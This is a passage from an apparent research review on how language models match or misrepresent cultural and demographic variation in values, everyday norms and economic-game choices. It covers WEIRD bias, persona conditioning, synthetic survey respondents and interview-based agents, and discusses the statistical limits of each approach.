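"Western" may not be quite the right label, though. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) measured each part of WEIRD separately in 64 countries and territories and compared their values with the answers of GPT-3.5 Instruct. When all five parts were used together to predict how close a country was to the model, only being rich and being Western were significant predictors, and being rich mattered more. The model represented East Asia and Russia relatively well. In Atari and colleagues' data, a nation's similarity to the model they tested also correlated with its income per person, at 0.85.

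Newer models still lean the same way. In Liu and colleagues' rankings, based on stated percentages, the United States came first for all six models, including two from Chinese companies, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of these surveys ask about subjects such as religion, family and politics, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model shares money.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

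The most detailed comparison concerns social norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviors, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, are in 10 situations, such as at a party. This gives 150 scenarios, each rated from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating in each society, five times per scenario.

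| Model | Compression ratio | Pattern correlation | Average error (points) | Too strict by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

All four models made societies look less than half as different as they are. Within each society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so a general tendency toward moderate ratings doesn't explain the small differences between societies. The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behavior. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the pattern correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

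Accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's pattern correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviors that people object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind, so the training data would contain more about them. This explanation is tentative because there were only 15 behaviors.

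Estimates were more accurate for more developed societies, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how typical a society's norms are and how much its average survey ratings vary between scenarios. More developed societies tend to have more typical norms and more varied ratings.

Changing the prompt helped a little. Prompting in the local survey languages of 16 societies raised the pattern correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread. In a smaller test with four societies, however, the extra spread matched real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful check because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the differences between them in English or Arabic. Asking GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the survey's participants, made almost no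 difference.

The researchers then removed the society's name from the prompt. For three of the models, the resulting ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, at 0.16 points away, with the United States second at 0.17. The United States wasn't close because it was a typical society in the models' estimates, since it ranked between 40th and 81st out of 90 in closeness to the average of the other societies.

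When Eriksson and colleagues instead ranked the 90 societies by how close their surveyed norms were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The United States therefore stands out less as a match for the default when the comparison uses Americans' surveyed norms than when it uses the model's picture of Americans.

The defaults were only slightly closer to the models' estimates for the United States (0.11 to 0.20 points away) than to their averages over all 90 societies (0.19 to 0.30 points away). The difference is about a tenth of a point on a scale five points wide, partly because the models' estimates differ little between societies.

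The human samples weren't nationally representative, so the exact ranks are uncertain. These are also norm ratings, not choices in games.

### An idealized character

Alternatively, the default may be an idealized, unusually generous character that matches no population. Several game results fit this description, including the near-equal splits that many models choose in dictator games and Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in final rounds.

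The norm ratings also suggest a character who follows the rules more closely than real people do. The four models were too strict on average, and they exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Their ratings varied 33% to 58% more across scenarios than people's average ratings did. These figures come from prompts that named a society, but prompts that didn't name one produced similar ratings.

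Atari and colleagues suggest that companies could make a model less like any human population by training it to avoid harmful content, since real people are sometimes hateful or dangerous.

But some models, such as Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept nearly everything in the dictator role. Their choices don't match any known population's either, but they are hardly those of an idealized person. So an idealized character describes at most some models in some situations.

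### A different bias on every topic

Boelaert and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, argue that a model's answers don't consistently resemble those of any one social group. They found that models gave strongly biased answers with little variation on each topic, and that the direction of the bias changed randomly between topics. A model might answer like one social group on one question and like a very different group on another. Their account of this pattern, which they call "machine bias", differs from both the view that models represent people well and the view that they consistently favor one social group.

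Other work offers some support for this. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a moral values questionnaire in eight languages and found that the answers varied considerably with the language. In games, the differences between models are often larger than the differences between societies.

Machine bias is compatible with rankings that repeatedly put the United States first. In the formula above, a large random error raises a model's distance from every society by a similar amount. With enough questions, a small but consistent lean toward American answers would put the United States first, even if most of the model's deviation from people were unrelated to any country.

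The norm study's compression ratios imply that the standard deviation between societies is roughly 0.6 points, while the models' average errors were 0.68 to 0.93 points. So even when a model was told which society to describe, its average error was larger than the typical difference between societies. Some of this error is systematic, such as the excessive strictness, so it isn't all machine bias. Still, the nearest country on a list is a poor guide to how a model will answer any particular question.

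### Where would the games place a model?

Most of the game studies described earlier compare models with a human average or a single population, and none of them ranks countries by how closely they match a model with no persona. The published averages allow only a rough comparison because stakes and instructions differ between studies.

In the dictator game, Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4%, near the top of the range of average gifts in the 15 populations of the second round of fieldwork (26% to 47%). This is well above Engel's average of 28%, so a model whose survey answers reflect Western values may share money quite differently from the Western students in most experiments.

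In the ultimatum game, four of the six models that Araujo and Uhlig tested made offers outside the range of the small-scale societies. GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 offered less than the Machiguenga (26%), while Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B offered more than people in Lamalera (58%). Llama 3.3 70B offered 44%, the usual average in industrialized societies. The small version of DeepSeek-R1 offered 33%, close to the 34% offered by Mapuche farmers in Chile.

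When models and societies are compared on a single measure, almost any model within the human range will be close to some society, so DeepSeek-R1's closeness to the Mapuche doesn't show that it has Mapuche preferences. Adding measures such as the smallest acceptable offer, gifts that the recipient can't reject, and willingness to punish would make accidental matches less likely.

A better test would give models the Global Preference Survey questions, or the task that Almås and colleagues used, without assigning a persona. It would then compare the models' answers with those from every country in the survey, one preference at a time.

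### What could cause the tilt?

The most obvious possible cause is the training text. About half of the text on the internet is in English, and Atari and colleagues note that billions of people had no internet access in 2023. They use the phrase "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" for the likely effect, which is that models trained mostly on text from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations come to resemble those populations.

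The amount of training text doesn't fully explain whose values a model matches, however. Qi and colleagues found that the number of internet users in a country was unrelated to how well GPT-3.5 Instruct matched that country's values. A measure of internet freedom, which includes censorship and obstacles to access, explained only part of the advantage of rich and Western countries. Internet freedom could also affect who gets to rate models' answers, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of the training text. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared three families of models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and found no consistent relationship between a model's ability in a language and how closely its answers matched people's values, although better ability did go with a closer match in Google's Gemma models.

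The second possible cause is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared base and assistant versions of small Llama 2 and Mistral models, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2 matched Americans than people in three other countries. A negative number means that it matched the other country better.

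| Country compared with the United States | Base Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other models showed similar trends, but the gap with Germany and Australia didn't change significantly. This is fairly direct evidence that later training can add to an American tilt, at least in these old models. Some of the change could come from how evenly the models spread their answers, though. A base model that spreads its answers evenly will look closer to countries where people do the same, as OLMo did with Mongolia.

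Chatbots don't always pick up the biases of whoever rates their answers. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model (the separate model that predicts ratings) used to train a chatbot called Starling, using 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. Yet Starling stayed close to its base model's preferences instead of adopting this ranking, presumably because such questions rarely came up in training. The ratings used in training also came from GPT-4 instead of people, so hiring a more diverse group of human raters would not have changed them.

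If a developer's location shaped a model's values, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models on a questionnaire about moral values and on 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce can be justified. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, being made in China reduced this tilt by only about a tenth. (Five models refused some of these questions and dropped out of that comparison.)

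With this measure, a model could match the Chinese average on the moral questionnaire exactly and still lean slightly towards Americans, because the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The gap was much larger for every model, so the models' tilt towards Americans is real.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes, because companies keep most details of their training secret. Chinese developers also train on a lot of English text, and some may have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged about DeepSeek. Such training would pass on American tendencies even without American raters.

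A third possible cause is the written rules used in training. Developers commonly train models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and the largest difference between Chinese participants and the models was on questions about caring for others and avoiding harm. Leaving out those questions reduced the American tilt by about a third. A rule against causing harm could plausibly produce the models' answers to them, and might also make a model reluctant to keep all the money in a dictator game or to pay to punish someone.

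The Chinese government requires models to reflect "socialist core values", but this evidently hasn't made them answer like the Chinese public. They might still follow the rule, because official values aren't the same as public opinion. To separate the effect of written rules from other causes, researchers would need to train copies of one base model under different rules, with the same text and raters, and compare how the copies play.

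## Conditioning on country, language and demographics

The easiest persona to write is a list of labels, such as a person's country, age and gender. A researcher can write one for almost anybody without interviewing them. But labels are of little use for predicting how a particular person shares money, so a fair test compares a model's answers with the best predictions possible from the labels, as well as with people's actual answers.

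### A persona for every respondent

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports the largest test of this kind, a virtual version of the Global Preference Survey. The researchers wrote a persona for each of about 70,000 of the survey's real respondents in 74 countries, giving the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skill (the survey's question about maths). They then asked models each survey question separately, so no answer could depend on an earlier one.

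Seven models answered in the languages of the original interviews: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini also answered in English, for a total of eight runs. All of these models are now old, and most were small and cheap even when they were new.

Each persona corresponds to a real person, so the study can test individual predictions as well as averages. But it covers only people whom Gallup interviewed in their country's most common survey language, which leaves out many people in multilingual countries. In South Africa, for example, only 316 of the 1,000 respondents remain.

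### A positive correlation can be tiny

The researchers correlated the models' scores with people's own scores separately in each country. Averaged over the eight runs, the correlation was positive in 92.5% of countries for altruism, 85.3% for negative reciprocity, 83.3% for positive reciprocity and 50.7% for trust.

These percentages are high, except the one for trust, but they show only how often the correlation was positive, not how large it was. A correlation measured on 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. If the true correlation were 0.05 in every country, it would come out positive in about 94% of them. A true correlation of either 0.1 or 0.5 would come out positive in nearly all of them.

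Regressions in the study's appendix predict each person's score from the matching persona's score. The average slope is 0.08 for altruism and 0.03 for trust. The slope equals the correlation if the models' scores are standardized like the survey's, and the correlation is even lower if the models' scores vary less than people's. A correlation of 0.08 would mean that the models' scores account for about 0.6% of the variation in people's altruism.

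The models' poor predictions may partly reflect how little country and demographics predict about individual preferences. According to Falk and colleagues, country, age, gender and self-rated maths skill together explain 13% of the variation in altruism, so a linear prediction from them could reach a correlation of at most √0.13, or 0.36. But country alone explains 12.3%. Within countries, the other three explain only about (13 − 12.3) / (100 − 12.3), or 0.8%, of the variation, which limits the correlation to 0.09. The table repeats the calculation for two other measures.

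| Measure | Models' slope, all countries together | Limit | Models' slope within countries | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Trust | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The limits within countries are rough because the published percentages are rounded. For altruism, the limit could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.12. Still, the models seem to predict altruism within a country about as well as these labels allow. They do much worse when all the countries are combined, where knowing the country would help a good predictor a lot.

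Controlling for age, gender and cognitive skill reduced the average slope across all six preferences from 0.09 to 0.02, while controlling for country left it at 0.09. So most of the match between models and people comes from demographics. But in the human data, country matters far more for altruism than demographics do.

### Why some models get trust backwards

The average for trust hides large differences between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation with people was positive in 85% of countries, but GPT-4o's was positive in only 22%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-4o usually ranked people the wrong way round.

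The likely reason is how the models link maths skill to trust. In the human data, trust rises by 0.05 standard deviations for each point of self-rated maths skill. The next table shows the corresponding change for each run.

| Run | Change in trust per point of maths skill | Countries with a positive correlation for trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.12 | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini, local languages | +0.08 | 84% |
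| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.04 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.01 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini, English | −0.05 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.08 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.12 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | 22% |

The order is the same in both columns. The survey's trust question is whether you assume that people have only the best intentions, and several models' answers apparently reflect a plausible but wrong stereotype that clever people are too worldly to agree. In this set, the error didn't disappear in better models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was the oldest model and GPT-4o one of the strongest.

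### Right direction, wrong size

The models did better on other demographic differences. The researchers checked 18 findings about how preferences vary with gender, maths skill and age, and the eight runs reproduced 94 of the 144 possible results, or 65%. A result counted as reproduced if it had the right sign and was statistically significant, or if it was insignificant in both people and the model. No run reproduced the relationship between age and altruism or between age and negative reciprocity.

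Models can get the direction of a difference right and still greatly exaggerate its size. With the other labels held equal, women score 0.10 standard deviations higher than men on altruism in the human data. In the models, this gap ranges from 0.09 to 0.45 and averages 0.31. For trust, the human gap is 0.07 and the models' average is 0.26. The models also exaggerate the difference associated with maths skill. In the human data, someone who rates their skill at 8 out of 10 scores about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on altruism than someone who rates it at 2. In the models, the difference averages nearly a full standard deviation.

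GPT-4o's gender gap in altruism is 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man about 62% of the time in the model's answers, compared with 53% in the human data. Gender explains about 4% of the variation in the model's altruism scores and 0.25% of the variation in people's. The model's stereotype is therefore much milder than "women are generous and men are selfish", but a researcher who used its answers to study gender would overestimate the gap by a factor of about four.

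Averaging several models would not fix this, because their assumptions are similar. The sizes of the demographic effects correlate at 0.82 on average between pairs of runs. The effects of differences between countries on cultural measures, such as individualism, correlate at only 0.30.

The models exaggerated gender differences more in countries where people hold stronger gender stereotypes. The researchers conclude that the models, particularly GPT-4o mini in English, have learned each country's gender norms. But the gender gaps the other models produced showed no consistent relationship with stereotypes, and there is a simpler explanation for their results. In the human data, men's and women's preferences differ less in poorer and less gender-equal countries, so a model that produced the same gap everywhere would exaggerate most in those countries, even if it had learned nothing about local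 norms.

### Countries in the wrong order

How well did the models rank countries? A rough answer follows from the slopes above. Let λ be the share of the variance in a model's scores that lies between countries. Then

overall slope = (1 − λ) × slope within countries + λ × slope between countries

For altruism, suppose that λ, the share of variance in the models' scores that is between countries, is 12.3%, as it is for people. The overall slope is 0.075 and the slope within countries is 0.082, so the slope between countries must be about 0.03. When models and people have the same spread between countries, this slope is also the pattern correlation. Perfect country averages would have raised the overall slope to 0.19. Even if λ were 50%, the pattern correlation would be only about 0.14. For trust, the same two assumptions give pattern correlations of 0.33 and 0.14. These figures are averages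 over eight runs and are approximate, but they suggest that naming the country did little to help the models predict how altruistic its people are.

The researchers also tried to reproduce 35 published findings about differences between countries. GPT-4o reproduced 13 of them, more than any other model, and GPT-4o mini in local languages reproduced one. In total, 53 of 280 attempts (19%) succeeded. (The appendix gives 58, but the individual runs add up to 53.) Random country scores would reproduce a finding about 5% of the time. One of the best-known findings from the survey is that people in richer countries are more patient, with a correlation of 0.63. In the models, this correlation ranged from −0.29 to 0.29.

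Most runs did reproduce the country-level finding that people are more altruistic in countries with strong family ties. The correlation is 0.27 in the human data and between 0.37 and 0.57 in the six runs that found it, so the models again exaggerated a weak relationship that sounds plausible.

Noise in the models' averages can't explain these failures. When the researchers split each country's personas into two random halves, the two sets of country averages correlated at about 0.99, so the averages are stable even though they are often inaccurate.

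The models matched individuals better in richer countries, but not in countries with more people or more internet users. The individual-level correlation is about 0.02 higher in a country ten times as rich, which matters only because the correlations are so small. Other evidence also suggests that models do better for populations that are well represented in their training data. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that errors in predicted life satisfaction were largest in underrepresented countries, and in *Beyond WEIRD*, GPT-4's answers to policy questions followed those of Americans more closely than those of Saudis and Emiratis.

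### Too few different answers

Within a country, the models gave about a quarter as many distinct scores as people did, averaged over all six preferences. For altruism, they gave about a tenth as many. DeepSeek-V3 gave all of its Botswanan personas the same altruism score, regardless of age, gender or math ability.

Counting distinct scores doesn't measure the spread within a society, since two models could use equally few scores, one with scores close together and the other with scores far apart. The count also makes people look more varied than they were, because the survey's organizers filled in some missing answers with estimates. Trust gives the cleanest comparison because it depends on a single question with 11 possible answers and no estimates. Even on that question, the most varied model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, used only about seven of the answers that people in a typical country gave.

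Best guesses of people's choices should vary less than the choices themselves. But the prompt instructed the model to take the role of the person described and make its own choice, which is a request for a simulation rather than a best guess.

### Country names in other surveys

Country labels sometimes work better than this. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compares average answers in the 27 EU countries with those of personas whose profiles include a country. Some models reproduced a meaningful part of the differences between countries on three survey outcomes without being adjusted to match national averages. But on one of these outcomes, the pattern correlation was only about 0.19 for both GPT and Grok.

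Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, tested conditioning on country names with questions closer to social preferences. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer World Values Survey questions as a person from each of 16 countries, then compared the country scores with those from the Global Preference Survey. The rank correlation was −0.07 for trust, −0.23 for altruism, 0.02 for positive reciprocity and 0.34 for negative reciprocity.

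These results are very uncertain because they cover only 16 countries. The 95% interval for trust runs from −0.55 to 0.45. The two surveys also ask different things, which makes the comparison harder. The World Values Survey's trust questions include confidence in institutions, and its proxy questions for altruism ask about membership in charitable and other groups. People's answers to the trust questions correlate at only 0.39 with trust in the Global Preference Survey, so a model that reproduced those answers perfectly would have scored 0.39, which is inside the interval.

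Naming a country worked fairly well for two other questions. Across countries, the model's answers correlated with people's answers to the same questions at 0.70 for satisfaction with household finances and 0.59 for how important people think work is. Perhaps the model's answers simply reflect which countries are rich. That doesn't help much with predicting altruism, since rich countries aren't consistently more altruistic.

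Naming the country also brought the model's distribution of answers closer to the human one, even though its ranking of countries on trust remained no better than chance. To match a country's distribution on a typical question, about 46% of the model's answers would have had to change when the country was not named, compared with 37% when it was. This comparison is approximate because the researchers could not confirm that the older runs used identical versions of the model and scoring procedure.

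The researchers then tried giving the model facts about each country through training instead. They took 658 scenarios, each with two contrasting answers, such as a more trusting one and a less trusting one. For each country, they trained a copy of the model to prefer the higher answer if the country scored above the world average on the relevant preference, and the lower answer otherwise. Each copy thus learned only whether its country was above or below average on each of six preferences. Mexico and Russia are below average on all six, so their copies received the same training.

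Without any country name in the prompt, the trust scores of these copies correlated at 0.74 with the Global Preference Survey and perfectly separated the seven above-average countries from the nine below-average ones. The researchers had put this information into the copies, but the result does show that the model can apply a fact about trust to new questions. The same training barely worked for negative reciprocity (a correlation of 0.01) and worked only somewhat for altruism (0.29). Even for trust, the correlation with people's own answers to the World Values Survey was 0.32, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.77. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues conclude that a model can retain a fact about a country without resembling its people.

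### Does the local language help?

A model might describe a country's customs more accurately when prompted in the local language, because much of the writing about everyday life there is in that language. In the study of everyday norms, prompting in local languages raised pattern correlations, but only by 0.04 to 0.12.

The two GPT-4o mini runs in the virtual survey show the opposite pattern. The model reproduced seven of the 35 findings about countries with English prompts, but only one with local-language prompts. Results within countries were mixed. The correlation for negative reciprocity was positive in 99% of countries with English prompts and 88% with local languages, while for trust it was positive in 36% with English and 84% with local languages. The stereotype that people who are good at maths are less trusting appeared only in English, so the same model can produce opposite stereotypes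 in different languages.

Translation could explain why local languages hurt the comparison between countries. Suppose the Turkish version of a question about revenge sounds slightly harsher than the English one. Every Turkish persona might then give a lower answer, which would lower Turkey's average without changing the ranking of people within Turkey. Gallup tested its wording on local people to avoid such problems. The virtual survey used Google Translate instead, except for Dari, which GPT-4o mini translated.

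The two runs differed in more than language, however. They took place about eight months apart, and a programming error, fixed before the English run, affected the local-language run. Whenever the model rated itself 0 out of 10, the program treated the answer as missing and asked again until it got another number. People who would never take revenge answer 0, so the error probably distorted the averages for negative reciprocity in particular.

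Language is also a poor substitute for naming the country. Spanish alone doesn't specify whether a model should answer for Mexico or Argentina, which fall on opposite sides of the world average for altruism.

### Synthetic agents for small-scale societies

Two of the researchers behind the country-trained copies had earlier tried a more detailed group label. González Bonorino and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a written profile of each of six small-scale societies and had it play the dictator and ultimatum games. To make each profile, a program searched Google for a question such as "What characterizes the Hadza tribe?" and copied the text of the top results. A second program picked the ten most relevant passages, and a stronger model summarized them under headings such as kinship, values and economic system. The researchers then prompted GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member of that society.

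The agent had 10 dollars, described as a day's work. It answered "yes" or "no" to each split from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and the researchers asked each question 100 times.

An agent could agree to make several offers or none, so it never chose a single amount. The table gives a rough average by weighting each offer by the number of times the agent agreed to make it. The human figures come from the paper.

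| Society | Human offers | Agent's offers | Human rejections, all offers | Agent's rejections of 10% to 30% | Agent's rejections of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 25% | 57% | 4.8% | 54% | 43% |
| Hadza | 26% | 55% | 24% | 77% | 17% |
| Tsimané | 30% | 56% | 0% | 68% | 41% |
| Orma | 31% | 58% | 4% | 72% | 46% |
| Aché | 40% | 55% | 0% | 73% | 39% |
| Yanomami | no data | 46% | no data | 91% | 63% |

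The human offers are approximate, because the paper describes the figures for the Machiguenga and the Orma as means in one place and medians in another, and the original fieldwork put the average Aché offer at 48% or 51%. The agents fail to reproduce even the modest differences between the human societies. Across the five societies with human data, the human offers span 15 percentage points and the agents' offers span 4, and the two orderings are unrelated. The Machiguenga are famous for their low offers, yet their agent agreed to offer 60% in 75 out of 100 trials, more often than any other agent.

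The agents' rejections match the field data a little better. In the field, the Hadza rejected more offers than the other four societies, and the Hadza agent rejected low offers most often of the five agents. But real Tsimané and Aché players rejected no offers, while their agents rejected about 70% of low offers and 40% of equal splits. The paper reports that the Hadza agent rejected significantly more low offers than the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents. Its statistical table supports this only for the Machiguenga, since the comparison with the Tsimané has a p-value of 0.2.

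The dictator game is harder to interpret. The prompt said that an experimenter proposed a split and asked whether the agent accepted it. Across all six societies, the agents accepted only 178 of 6,600 splits (2.7%). Real dictators have to choose a split, so we can't tell from these answers how much an agent would give. The Yanomami agent agreed to give nothing only once in 100 tries. A selfish dictator would agree to that split, yet the first version of the paper describes this agent as close to the selfish player of economic theory because it agreed to so few gifts.

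### What the agents could be useful for

The researchers present the agents as a way to prepare fieldwork, not as a replacement for it. Experiments in remote communities are expensive, and a badly worded instruction can waste a trip. An agent could help test instructions, suggest hypotheses about groups that nobody has studied, or choose suitable materials. In one demonstration, the researchers needed two foods that Aché participants would value for an experiment on whether people become attached to things they own. The Aché agent suggested palm pith and guava. The suggestion is helpful if somebody checks it with Aché people before the experiment.

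This use is reasonable because a wrong suggestion does little harm when fieldworkers will test it anyway. Calling models useful in this way is also a much weaker claim than the claim in the paper's title that they "model non-WEIRD populations". A pilot that predicted frequent rejections among the Tsimané would mislead an experimenter who used it to decide how many participants to recruit.

The excess rejections probably come from GPT-3.5 itself, because without any profile it rejected nearly every offer up to and including half. Adding the profiles made it accept more offers, which moved it towards the human results, but it still rejected more offers than people did. The researchers instead suggest that the profiles may reflect how these societies have changed, since groups that trade more in markets tend to behave more like Western ones.

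Another problem is that most of the people who wrote the descriptions were from WEIRD populations, as the researchers acknowledge. Common sources included Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. Such articles tend to stress the Hadza's tradition of sharing, and one Hadza agent refused an offer of 6 dollars out of 10 because getting more than the other player would violate the group's egalitarian values. Real Hadza do share food widely, but they make some of the lowest offers in these games. An outsider's summary of a culture can therefore be true and still be a poor guide to how people play an anonymous game for cash.

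A third problem is that the published field results could have leaked into the agent's answers through its web searches as well as its training data. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja accept in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, a revised version of the paper, that their test doesn't meet the standard of using results the model can't have seen. They propose profiling an unstudied group and running the agent before anyone does the fieldwork, which would be a much better test. Leakage would make any match less convincing, but the main difficulty here is that there are so few matches.

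Finally, the hundred answers from each profile differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. The revised paper says that the method doesn't model variation within a population, and that each agent represents a typical member. Its significance tests show that answers differ between societies by more than this randomness would produce, but answers from a second profile of the same society, built from different web pages, might differ just as much from the first. The researchers could have tested this by writing ten profiles of each society and comparing the variation between profiles of the same society with the variation between societies.

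### How labels do on each test

| Test | Result with labels alone |
|---|---|
| Level | Unreliable. The small-scale agents offered 15 to 32 percentage points more than the human figures. |
| Compression ratio | Well below 1 where researchers have measured it, at 0.43 to 0.49 for everyday norms. |
| Pattern correlation | Weak for altruism, at roughly 0 to 0.15 in the virtual survey. Better on some other topics, such as satisfaction with household finances. |
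| Within-society spread | Probably too small. The models used far fewer distinct answers than people did, but nobody has reported the standard deviations. |
| Share of variance explained by a label | Too large for gender and maths skill in most models. |
| Individual-level correlation | About 0.1 or less within countries. Close to the limit for altruism and near zero for trust. |

The low individual-level correlations arise mostly because the labels in each persona say too little about the individual. Controlling for country, age, gender and level of skill reduced the average slope in the virtual survey to 0.014, and no model could do much better, because the only other fact in the persona was the person's region. The poor country rankings, however, are the models' own failure, since the Global Preference Survey shows real differences between countries and the models had each country's name.

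A researcher can download the average for any country in that survey. A model's estimate would be more valuable for a place with no survey, but many such places are poor and rarely appear in training data. The evidence suggests that models do worse there.

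## Conditioning on what a person has said and done

It is hard to predict how generous a woman is if we know only that she is 40 and lives in Peru, and easier if she has also answered related questions. In the Global Preference Survey, altruism and positive reciprocity (willingness to return favours) correlate at 0.33 within countries, so a simple prediction of someone's altruism from their reciprocity would correlate with their actual answer at 0.33. A prediction from age, gender and self-rated maths skill could reach only about 0.09.

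The limit is higher because the related answer is more informative than the labels. Within a country, the related answer explains about 11% of the variation in altruism, while the labels explain less than 1%. An earlier answer to the same question usually explains the most. If people's answers correlate at 0.60 on retest, predicting that each person will repeat their old answer gives a correlation of 0.60 between predicted and actual answers.

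Extra facts about a person improve a model's predictions only if they are relevant and the model interprets them correctly. People's willingness to return favours (positive reciprocity) barely correlates with their willingness to retaliate (negative reciprocity). A model that takes returning favours as a sign that someone also forgives insults would therefore predict less accurately with that fact than without it.

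### What a normalised score hides

Many studies of this kind divide the model's correlation with people by people's correlation with themselves on retest. Suppose a model's answers correlate with people's at 0.30, and people's own answers correlate at 0.60 when they answer again. The normalised score is

0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

The model captures much less than half of what anyone could know about these people. A correlation of 0.30 means that the model's answers account for 0.30², or 9%, of the variation in people's answers. If 60% of the variation is stable, the model's answers account for 9/60, or 15%, of the stable part.

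A normalised score of 1 means the model predicts a person's answer as well as their own earlier answer does. A model can score higher, and one that reached the retest ceiling, which is 0.77 here, would score 1.29.

The score also doesn't show how reliable the question is. If people's own answers correlated at only 0.20, a model with a correlation of 0.10 would score 0.50 too. And because correlations ignore level and spread, a model could score 0.50 while predicting that people are more generous and more alike than they are.

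Some studies instead normalise accuracy by dividing the share of answers the model gets right by the share that people repeat. This gives credit for guessing. If people repeat 80% of their answers and random guesses are right 30% of the time, guessing scores 0.38.

### Two-hour interviews

The best-known interview agents come from Park and colleagues' study of 1,052 Americans who answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Its latest version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, describes how an AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, asking about their life story and views on society and following up on their answers. The researchers then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

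For comparison, they built agents from the same people's survey answers, from the interview and surveys together, from a short paragraph each person wrote about themselves, and from four demographic facts (age, gender, race and political ideology). The table gives normalised scores for the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), the Big Five personality traits, and economic games played for real money.

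| Information in the prompt | General Social Survey (accuracy) | Personality (correlation) | Economic games (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Short self-description | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Surveys | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Interview and surveys | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

On the General Social Survey, interview agents correctly predicted people's answers 65.7% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The demographic agents' accuracy works out to about 59%. The interview therefore added about seven percentage points, which is roughly a third of the gap between the demographic agents' accuracy and people's own consistency.

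Some of this gain comes from answers the person mentioned in the interview while talking about something else. The rest comes from inference, such as working out that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The result excludes 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, so simple repetition doesn't explain it. Deleting 80% of each interview lowered the score only to 0.79.

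The economic games were a dictator game, both roles of a trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. Interview agents had the highest average, but none of the differences between the five types of agent was statistically significant, so Park and colleagues don't count the games among the areas where interviews clearly help.

The averages for the games are also very imprecise. The scores had a standard deviation of about 2.8 across participants, so each average has a margin of error of about 0.17 in either direction. The likely reason is that the study, as Peng and colleagues noted, correlated answers across questions for each person. A correlation over only five decisions is unstable, and dividing it by the person's own retest correlation produces enormous values whenever that is close to zero. (The study reaches the same conclusion using average errors, which don't have this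 problem.)

With per-person correlations, even a clear improvement would not have shown that the model can tell generous people from selfish ones.

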